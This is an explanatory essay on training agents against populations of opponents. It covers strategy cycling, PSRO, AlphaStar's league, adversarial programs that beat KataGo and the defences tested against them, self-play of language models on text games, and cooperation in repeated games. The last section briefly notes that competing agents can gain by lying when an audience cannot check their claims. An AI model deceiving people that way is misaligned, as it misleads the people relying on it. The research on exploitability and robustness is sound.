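Training an agent against the latest version of itself works only if beating that version makes the agent better in general. In games where strategies beat each other in a cycle, such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent can keep winning without improving. Training against a varied population of opponents prevents much of this cycling, but it doesn't guarantee that the final agent is hard to exploit. For example, a Go program far stronger than any human lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

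### Cycling, forgetting and mismatched opponents

Researchers in coevolution ran into these problems in the 1990s. They evolved several populations of programs at once and scored each program on its results against members of the other populations. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two long-standing difficulties in the field. Populations cycle through strategies that each beat the one before, and they forget skills that are useless for a while but then become useful again.

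In a 1998 experiment, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator robots against prey robots. Predators scored by catching prey, and prey by escaping. The populations tended to return to strategies they had already used instead of getting steadily better at hunting and escaping. If all the current prey dodge left, a predator gains nothing from being able to catch prey that dodge right. Selection then stops preserving that ability, and once predators lose it, dodging right works again.

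As in self-play, training also stalls when one side gets so far ahead that the other always loses.

One remedy for forgetting is to keep an archive of old opponents. In 2003, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed a "Nash memory", which searches for an equilibrium mixture of the strategies found so far and stores the strategies in it. A new strategy then has to do well against a mixture of old and new opponents instead of only the latest ones.

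### Splitting a game into a ranking and a cycle

How much an archive helps depends on how cyclic the game is. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any two-player zero-sum game with identical roles is the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the margin by which agent $v$ beats agent $w$, so that $\phi(w,v) = -\phi(v,w)$. An agent's rating is its average margin against all $n$ agents, counting 0 against itself:

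$$f(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\phi(v,w)$$

The ranking part of a match is the difference between the two ratings, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1. A's rating is (0 + 3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, B's is (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0, and C's is (1 − 3 + 0)/3 = −2/3.

| Match | Margin | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
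| B against C | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| C against A | 1 | −4/3 | 7/3 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each win is worth 7/3. It is much larger than the ranking part here, so the ratings predict the wrong winner in one match. They predict that A beats C by 4/3, but A loses by 1.

The ratings also depend on which other agents are in the population. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's rating to 1/4 and raises B's to 3/4, so B takes first place although no agent plays differently. The equilibrium mixture avoids this problem. It plays A 3/7 of the time, B 1/7 and C 3/7, and a copy of C would only share C's 3/7. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore compare whole populations by letting each play its best mixture against the other's.

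Most games are partly cyclic. In a game with no cyclic part, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them. Self-play works well in such a game, because it also supplies opponents of the right strength. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's margins average zero, so any gain against some opponents comes with losses against others.

For games with a large cyclic part, Balduzzi and colleagues suggest training several specialists. Their method trains each agent in the population's equilibrium mixture only against the agents it already beats or ties with. Training agents against opponents that beat them can make the population less varied. For example, if rock trains to stop losing to paper, it becomes more like scissors. They tested the method on a related game and on Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area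 by placing more coins there. For the same amount of training, the specialists did better than populations produced by three other methods, and the final agent from self-play did worst. The method can work badly in games where every agent has its own narrow trick, because it collects large numbers of specialists that can each beat only one opponent.

### Are strong players less cyclic?

The games that people like to play may have fewer cycles among strong players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, imagine a game's strategies arranged from the weakest at the bottom to the strongest at the top. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. Few strategies are close to perfect, and few lose to everything. In between are many styles of play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses,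 so the shape looks like a spinning top.

Part of this picture follows from a proof that many games contain extremely long cycles. Suppose each strategy's opening moves signal an identification number. Two strategies read each other's numbers, look up in a shared table which of them should win, and play to produce that result. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain one very long cycle. Tic-tac-toe leaves room for 47 such strategies before the result is settled, and Go for at least $2^{1000}$. These strategies play poorly, and no person would use them.

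The proof doesn't show that cycles become rarer near the top, so Czarnecki and colleagues looked for this pattern in nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 players from search programs, varying how far ahead the programs searched and including some designed to lose. For StarCraft II, a strategy video game, they used agents from an existing training run. They worked out how every player did against every other and took the players in the equilibrium mixture as the first group. They then removed that group, found the equilibrium among the remaining players, and repeated this until no players were left. In all nine games, the groups were largest at intermediate strength and smaller at both ends. In Blotto, by contrast, which game theorists study but few people play for fun, the groups kept growing towards the top.

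The shape of a game determines how varied a training population has to be. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a population contains a complete group, any newcomer that beats every member belongs to a stronger group. They also tested a simple training process that started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a player that beat the population on average, always choosing the weakest such player to make the test hard. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest player in almost every experiment. A single opponent was enough in a game with no cycles, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic game.

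If the hypothesis is right, a program that starts out strong needs to train against fewer kinds of opponent. Search or training on human games can start it above the widest part of the spinning top, which may help explain why plain self-play worked so well in Go.

However, the test covered a tiny and fairly uniform sample of strategies. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently. Search programs that differ mainly in how far they look ahead may also play in similar ways. An odd strategy that beats a strong player could easily be missing from such a sample.

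### Policy-space response oracles

The most widely studied way to train with a population is a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. It repeats four steps:

1. Play all the agents in the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
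2. Choose a mixture of these agents, usually an equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture, which stay fixed during training.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, the method finishes once it has all three moves.

| Population | Equilibrium among its members | Best response |
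|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 |

An agent that answers only the latest opponent plays paper, then scissors, then rock, and repeats this cycle forever. The agent in the table gives the same first two answers, but after scissors it has no reason to go back to rock, because it also remembers rock and paper.

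The choice of mixture in step 2 also matters. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are special cases of PSRO with different mixtures. Fictitious play, for example, gives every past strategy equal weight. After rock and paper, it adds paper a second time, because paper scores 1/2 against an even mixture of the two, while scissors scores 0. Scissors becomes the only best response once paper outnumbers rock by more than two to one.

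PSRO can be slow in larger games, and in the worst case it has to add every strategy in the game. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, applied a version with exact best responses to games with ten strategies. It needed only a few rounds when the strategies had a clear order of strength. Changing one strategy to create a cycle made it take longer, because the equilibrium then included more strategies.

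When the new agents are neural networks, step 3 finds only an approximate best response. Training may stop either because no better response exists or because the learning method failed to find one. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for the point where a search with the available computing power found no way to beat the population.

### AlphaStar's league

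DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, is probably the best-known program trained with a population. Its networks first learned from human games. They then played in a league made up of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones, with three roles:

- **Main agents** trained against themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents they found hardest more often.
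- **Main exploiters** trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that its members had in common.

Exploiters did not have to play well in general. The researchers periodically reset them to the network trained on human games so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of continuing to exploit an old one. Frozen copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, so the main agents had to keep their defences. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as a way to cover the different styles of play found at the main agents' skill level. However, how thoroughly a league finds weaknesses depends on its exploiters, which have limited time to train before the main agents change.

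### Recent advances

In 2026, researchers improved how PSRO chooses its next agent, how much data it needs and what kind of agent it trains. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on rules that choose the mixture using only the population's own payoff table. For any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which training either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a rule that used information about the whole game would need only a few additions.

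Zhang and colleagues therefore judge a population by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. If the population contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium of its payoff table is to play paper every time, which loses 1 per round to scissors. But playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds of the time loses at most 1/3 per round on average, so the population's exploitability is 1/3. In each training iteration, their method produces several candidate agents, estimates how far each would lower the population's exploitability, and adds the best one. It also adds the opponent that did best against the improved population.

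In tests on Goofspiel, a bidding card game, the population's estimated exploitability was 0.05 after about 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.19 for the standard method and 0.13 for the best of the other methods tested. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, the standard method did about as well.

PSRO needs many training games, partly because each player's new agent is trained on separate games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) record one set of games and use it to train new agents for all the players. These games contain few examples of moves that the current population doesn't make, but the best response may depend on those moves. Deliberately varying the recorded play gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of games.

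In the rock-paper-scissors experiments described in the first section, Hennes and colleagues replaced the neural networks in PSRO with programs written by a language model. When they ran standard PSRO on the same game, its networks lost an average of 109 points per match to the 43 tournament programs, while the language model's programs won on average. They also tried 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against three opponents: an equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls and a player who folds whenever possible.

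| Method | Average result per match | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Programs improved by evolutionary search | 49 | 4 |
| Neural networks | 13 | 58 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 40 | 0 |

The programs do better on average than the equilibrium strategy because they adapt to weak opponents. A player can read how one of them does this. It estimates how often the opponent folds, then calculates whether a raise is worth it. As a result, it bluffs constantly against the player who folds and never against the player who calls.

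The language model had to be told which opponents its programs would face. When Hennes and colleagues left the opponents out of its instructions in rock-paper-scissors, its programs still averaged 135 points per match but lost 614 points to their toughest opponent. The poker tests also used only three opponents, too few to reveal most weaknesses, and the researchers don't know whether the approach would work in games as large as Stratego or StarCraft.

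### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used far more computing power to look for weaknesses in a Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learns by self-play with search, much like AlphaZero. The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

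Their adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, which was too strong to learn from, so training began with an older, weaker version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

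The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing when that would end the game with the adversary ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained another adversary.

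The second adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's own stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the group. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

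The adversary is a bad Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle includes one of the strongest players in the world, although under the spinning-top picture, rankings at that level should be mostly clear. The same adversary also won some games against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts who learned the trick could beat several of these programs consistently.

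### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, since a real attacker would also adapt.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Search by the defended program (simulations per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
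| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

After the original attack, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting a small fraction of self-play games, at most a few tenths of a percent, from positions containing dangerous rings. The updated program defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat it with larger or differently shaped rings. Another adversary used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version that ran 512 simulations per move, well above what KataGo needs to be superhuman. It was less effective when KataGo searched more.

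The second defence was an arms race. The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. About 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its normal play. With modest search, each version learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final version at the highest search setting. All the adversaries used rings, and the differences between them looked minor to human players.

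The researchers also trained a separate adversary that had not taken part in the arms race. It won 81% of games against the final defended version when that version ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096 simulations. The original adversary had won 97% against undefended KataGo at 4,096 simulations, so the arms race made attacks harder. It also required a lot of computing power, because finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

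The third defence tested whether the type of network was to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and such a network might fail to recognise that a large ring is a single group in danger. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never met this program, won 2.5% of games against it when it ran 512 simulations per move. (The researchers also cite work by another group on a network that combines both designs, which coped better with ring positions but still made mistakes.)

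With the convolutional design ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never face a proper attack on a ring. It can then learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in all its own games but fails on rings. They suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them, or using methods such as PSRO that maintain a varied population. A program could also keep learning while in use, so attackers would not have a fixed target.

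### Why winning doesn't rule out weaknesses

An agent can do very well against its training opponents and still be highly exploitable, because the opponent that would beat it most badly may not be among them.

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and chooses its moves at random, unless the opponent's first ten moves match a particular sequence. In that case, it plays rock for the rest of the match. An opponent who knows the sequence can win all 990 remaining rounds. An opponent who starts with ten random moves produces the sequence once in 59,049 matches. Even if that opponent always fully exploits the weakness, the agent loses only about 0.017 points per match on average. Training would barely penalize the weakness, and ordinary testing would probably miss it.

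The earlier theorem about low regret doesn't rule out such weaknesses. A network in self-play learns mainly about moves that it or its opponent tries, so it may have high regret without anyone noticing.

For the same reason, a search for weaknesses gives only a lower limit on exploitability. The adversary with a 97% win rate shows that KataGo is at least that exploitable. When an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed, as happened after the researchers patched KataGo's passing and trained again.

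One reply, which has some merit, is that these losses don't matter much because they happen in positions that normal play never reaches. KataGo still beats every human who plays ordinary Go, and its adversary wouldn't win a tournament against amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues also found the longest cycles among strategies that people rarely use. For someone who wants a training partner or an analysis of ordinary games, average strength is probably the right measure.

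But an opponent who wants to win can choose which positions come up, so the rarity of a position excuses a weakness only when nobody has a reason to look for it. After the attack became public, human players could learn and use it without a computer, and players online found further ring positions that worked. Czarnecki and colleagues note that training algorithms can run into weak but effective strategies that people would not think of playing, and that human players found exploits against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

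People also don't find the ring positions very strange. Tseng and colleagues point out that a novice can learn to defend against the attack from a simple explanation, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it after training on many examples.

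## Does skill learned in games carry over to other tasks?

Researchers can test whether skill at games carries over to mathematics in language models, because these models can both play games and answer mathematics questions in text. A network trained only to play Go cannot read a mathematics problem. Since 2025, several research groups have trained small language models on games such as tic-tac-toe and found that they then scored higher on mathematics and science questions. Most of this gain probably comes from learning to reason step by step and to give a usable answer. There is much less evidence that strategic skill itself carries over.

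Skill learned in a game can carry over to new opponents, new games, or tasks that are not games, but skill that carries over to one of these may not carry over to the others. KataGo's skill did not fully carry over to new opponents even within Go. A model that practises arithmetic while playing poker might get better at algebra without getting better at bargaining.

### Self-play with text games

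Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one of three cards and there is a single round of betting. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods that they value differently, and whoever gains more value wins. One model plays both sides:

1. A prompt tells the model which player it is and describes the current state of the game.
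2. The model writes out its reasoning and then its move.
3. A program extracts the move, updates the game and prompts the model again as the other player.
4. At the end, the winner receives +1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw.
5. If a player did better than usual for that game and role, training makes everything the model wrote as that player more likely, including the reasoning. If the player did worse than usual, training makes it less likely.

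Step 5 uses a separate running average for each role because one role often has an advantage. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win, worth +1, then counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. When Liu and colleagues left out these averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

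*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. Its method credits each move only with the rewards that follow it.

### New opponents and new games

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained two separate agents for each game, one per role, starting from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Before each move, an agent writes down what it thinks the opponent intends, what move it thinks the opponent expects, its own intention, and the reply it predicts. Training rewards guesses that match the opponent's actual notes and moves.

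He and colleagues then tested each agent on a harder game related to the one it had trained on. The table shows gains on a 100-point scale. For games with a first and second player, the gains are averaged over both positions.

| Training game | Gain | Unseen game | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 18.9 | Connect Four | 10.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 21.8 | Leduc hold'em | 9.6 |
| Small Hanabi | 21.7 | Larger Hanabi | 13.1 |

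The gains in unseen games are about half as large, though this depends on the opponent. Against stronger search programs, the agents gained 7.5 points in tic-tac-toe and 12.0 in Connect Four. Yuan and colleagues also report gains in these unseen games, including 28.7% in Leduc hold'em for a model trained on all three of their games.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested broader transfer, from two word games to seven other games, including an auction. The models first imitated dialogues written mostly by larger models, then trained on recorded games against themselves. The self-play update also accounts for how a player's move will affect what the other player learns.

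| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.5 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7 | 61.0 | 64.3 |

(These are averages of the seven scores. The paper gives 51.5 for the untrained Qwen3-14B, which does not match the model's individual scores.) At least half of each gain came from imitation. Wang and colleagues also had the models imitate games of 20 Questions, which require good questions but no guesses about an opponent's plans. This raised Llama's average to 55.2 but lowered Qwen's to 55.1, so much of Llama's gain in particular may come from general practice with games.

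Results against new opponents are mixed. After SPIRAL training on three games, Liu and colleagues' model won 54% of Kuhn poker games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 22%. But when He and colleagues tested a SPIRAL model against equilibrium strategies, it scored lower than Qwen3-4B without game training, with 63.7 versus 70.4 in Kuhn poker and 56.0 versus 58.8 in Leduc hold'em. The comparison is probably not entirely fair, because the SPIRAL model started from an earlier version of Qwen3-4B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

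A high score against an equilibrium strategy doesn't show that a model is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is easy to exploit, yet it breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move at random with equal probability. In poker, an equilibrium opponent punishes some mistakes but doesn't look for a player's particular weaknesses.

The choice of training opponent also affects what carries over. Yuan and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed expert. When moving first, the model trained against the expert scored higher than the self-play model in tic-tac-toe (88 compared with 75) but lower in Connect Four (20 compared with 31). After similar training in Kuhn poker, the model scored exactly zero in every other game, possibly because it had stopped producing valid moves in them.

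### Mathematics and science questions

Two further studies build on SPIRAL and use the same three games. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changed how training rewards the model's reasoning, and *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added many computer-generated games. The table gives average percentage scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. A "base" model has learned to continue text but has had little or no training in following instructions.

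| Study | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, model working alone | Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, copies debating | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, copies cooperating | Qwen3-4B | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.1 | 43.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 64.9 |

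The studies used different tests and marking, so only the gains within a row are meaningful. (Feng and colleagues' row leaves out a programming test, on which their model rose from 67.9 to 77.9.)

Some of the most striking gains on single tests come from very few questions. Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 10 percentage points on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Feng and colleagues report that their model's score on it doubled from 10% to 20%. The test combines two 15-question exams, so each gain is three more correct answers.

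The small gain for Yuan and colleagues' model working alone comes almost entirely from one multiple-choice algebra test, where its score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. Before any game training, copies of the same model scored 80.7 on that test when they debated, so the model working alone was probably losing marks for something other than its algebra, such as the form of its answers.

The debates provide better evidence that a social skill carries over. Yuan and colleagues classified the debating models' errors on a set of difficult science questions. After game training, failures such as ignoring the other model or drifting off the task fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and similar problems fell by about 7%. It is less clear that each kind of game teaches a matching skill. They argue that cooperative training helps most when models cooperate, but in that setting the model trained on Kuhn poker,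 a competitive game, had the same average score as the model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative one (81.5).

### Does winning reward the right kind of reasoning?

Feng and colleagues identify two barriers to transfer. First, a player can win with rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen", instead of methods that would also work in mathematics, such as listing the possible cases and calculating the expected payoff of each. Second, the rules of a game stay the same, whereas a mathematics problem changes as the solver breaks it into parts, so a model can win games without learning to build on its earlier conclusions.

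Their method uses another language model, GPT-4, to grade the reasoning in a sample of the games. If $A$ is how much better than usual the player did, training uses

$$A_{\text{new}} = \varphi A + 0.2\,\psi$$

Here $\varphi$ grades how abstract the reasoning is, from 0 (tied to the game) to 1 (abstract), and $\psi$ grades how it changes over the game, from −1 (gets worse) to 1 (gets better). Suppose a player wins and $A$ is 1. The win counts as 1.2 if the reasoning gets the best grades and −0.2 if it gets the worst. In the second case, training discourages that way of playing even though it won.

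On the eight tests in the table above, SPIRAL's method averaged 37.5 when Feng and colleagues ran it. Adding $\varphi$ raised the average to 40.8, and adding $\psi$ too raised it to 43.3. These results fit their account of the barriers, but they don't show what agents learn from winning alone, since GPT-4 now supplies part of the reward. Liu and colleagues had reported 44.5 for the original method, from nearly the same starting average. The two runs of SPIRAL therefore differ by 7.0 points, more than the 5.8 points that Feng and colleagues' changes added.

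### What more games add

SPIRAL's three games are simple enough that there is soon less to learn from self-play. In Li and colleagues' runs, draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31% by the end of training, and a draw provides little information about which moves were good.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5 design new games and code them within fixed templates that handle rewards and hidden information. A second model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions ever produced different results. This added 26 games to the original three, for a total of 29, and produced hundreds of variants. Draws then stayed at 15% or below.

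With so many games, the model plays each one only a few times, so a separate running average for each game is unreliable. Li and colleagues estimate the expected result by combining the results of other plays of the same game with a prediction based on similar games. If four other plays average +0.5 and similar games suggest +0.1, the expected result is +0.3. This is subtracted from the actual result, so a win, worth +1, counts as +0.7 before a further adjustment for the position. Self-play with this method averaged 64.9 on the reasoning tests, compared with 62.7 with SPIRAL's running averages.

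Self-play was only the last stage of training, however. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the games against itself. Imitation raised the average from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then added 2.4 points. On three other models, self-play added 2.8, 0.9 and 0.3 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because they seem to come from the best of several saved versions, while Li and colleagues tested each imitation model only at the end of training.

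Adding more families of games helped more than adding more recorded games. With the same number of recorded games, training by imitation produced an average of 59.1 with 4 families and 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the average stopped rising after about 1,000 recorded games.

### Other explanations for the gains

Yuan and colleagues' reward favours short answers, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the gains by themselves. The reward also includes a penalty of 10 for an invalid move, while a game is worth at most 4, so learning to answer in the required form is a large part of what the training rewards.

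Li and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by having Qwen3-4B-Base imitate several kinds of text from the same larger model.

| Text imitated | Average on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| New and original games, moves only | 28.8 |
| SPIRAL's three games, with reasoning | 60.6 |
| Problems unrelated to games, with reasoning | 60.8 |
| New and original games, with reasoning | 62.5 |

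Learning only the format made the model much worse, because it began to answer without reasoning first. But training on worked solutions to ordinary problems raised its score by 15.3 points, compared with 17.0 for the full set of games. So most of the improvement doesn't require games or competition. Another model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, scored higher after training on the ordinary problems (53.7) than after training on the games (47.9).

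The games still have advantages. Researchers need known answers to ordinary problems so that they can discard wrong solutions, whereas the rules of a game determine who wins. Qwen3-4B-Base also scored higher in mathematics after training on games (45.7) than after training on ordinary problems (40.6), although over 40% of the ordinary problems were mathematical. Li and colleagues suggest this is because many of the new betting and trading games involve arithmetic.

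Training may also draw out abilities that a model already has. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random, apparently because training can strengthen useful habits they already had. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Llama started from an average of just 23.9, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its small gain.

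Scores in the games themselves show a similar pattern. The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash from Liu and colleagues' tests.

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Average over six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | Not tested |
| Base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| Base model after self-play | 54.3% | 53.9% | 59.5% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 52.7% | 48.5% | 57.6% |

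The base model won less often than a player choosing moves at random, probably because it often made illegal moves or misunderstood the rules. Self-play fixed this, but general instruction tuning had almost the same effect. On new variants of the games, Li and colleagues' final model won only 42.5% of its matches against an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that any reward would be enough. When the model trained against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed. Training against fixed language models helped, but less than self-play. These experiments don't fully rule out the idea, because rewards against a random opponent still depend on how well the model plays. A more direct test would keep self-play but decide the winner of each game by a coin toss.

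The model used some of the same reasoning habits in games and mathematics. Late in training, it worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because fewer mathematics problems call for it. This overlap does not show that the model learned these habits from the games.

Self-play seems to improve reasoning more than imitation does. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 on the reasoning tests after self-play, but only 39.7 after learning to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The model already trained to reason started at an average of 60.4, which rose to 61.8 with self-play and fell to 58.3 with imitation.

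### How well do models play without game training?

He and colleagues also tested several models from 2025 that they had not trained on the games. The scores are again out of 100, averaged over moving first and second where that applies.

| Model | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Small Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.1 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 65.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.5 | 58.1 | 72.9 |
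| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 61.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 60.6 | 58.5 |

No model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash led in poker, while GPT-5-mini was far ahead in Connect Four. Among the Qwen3 models, larger size helped a lot in Hanabi but not in Connect Four. These scores show how uneven skill can be across games, but they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026 because much stronger models have come out since.

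Skill can also differ between the two sides of one game. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, another 2025 model, on a word game in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word while the defender tries to work out what it is. o3 won fairly often as the defender but struggled as the attacker, which required it to predict and steer what the other player would say.

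## When does competition produce cooperation, collusion or deception?

A skilled player need not be aggressive. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other later for what it does now, and this threat can keep both cooperating. Sellers can use the same threat to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Agents competing to persuade an audience can gain by lying if the audience can't check their claims.

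### Threats that sustain cooperation

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. Both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. As long as both cooperate, each expects a total of

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

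A player who defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, for a total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Multiplying both totals by $1-\delta$ shows that cooperating is at least as good if $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least 1/2. A match then lasts two rounds or more on average. (Alger and Weibull's condition for cooperation in this game has the same form, with assortativity in place of the chance of another round.)

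Tit-for-tat punishes defection less severely, so sustaining cooperation requires a higher $\delta$. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which totals $5/(1-\delta^2)$. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if $\delta$ is 2/3 or more.

The threat also works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know the tenth round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Since both will defect in the tenth round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round, just as it rules out passing in the centipede game.

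Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. The outcome can depend on the initial mix of strategies. When matches last ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat scores 30 points against itself and 9 against a constant defector, while a defector scores 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against another defector. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, and dies out below that.

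### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first, although it was the simplest entry. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though all the entrants knew it had won the first.

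Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a single match, because it never defects more often than its opponent has. It won overall by scoring well in most of its matches, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. In the first tournament, the top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first.

Axelrod then treated the second tournament as a population, letting each program's share grow in proportion to its score. Only one of the top 15 programs was not nice. It did well early on by exploiting weak programs, but it declined as they became rare. Tit-for-tat became the most common program.

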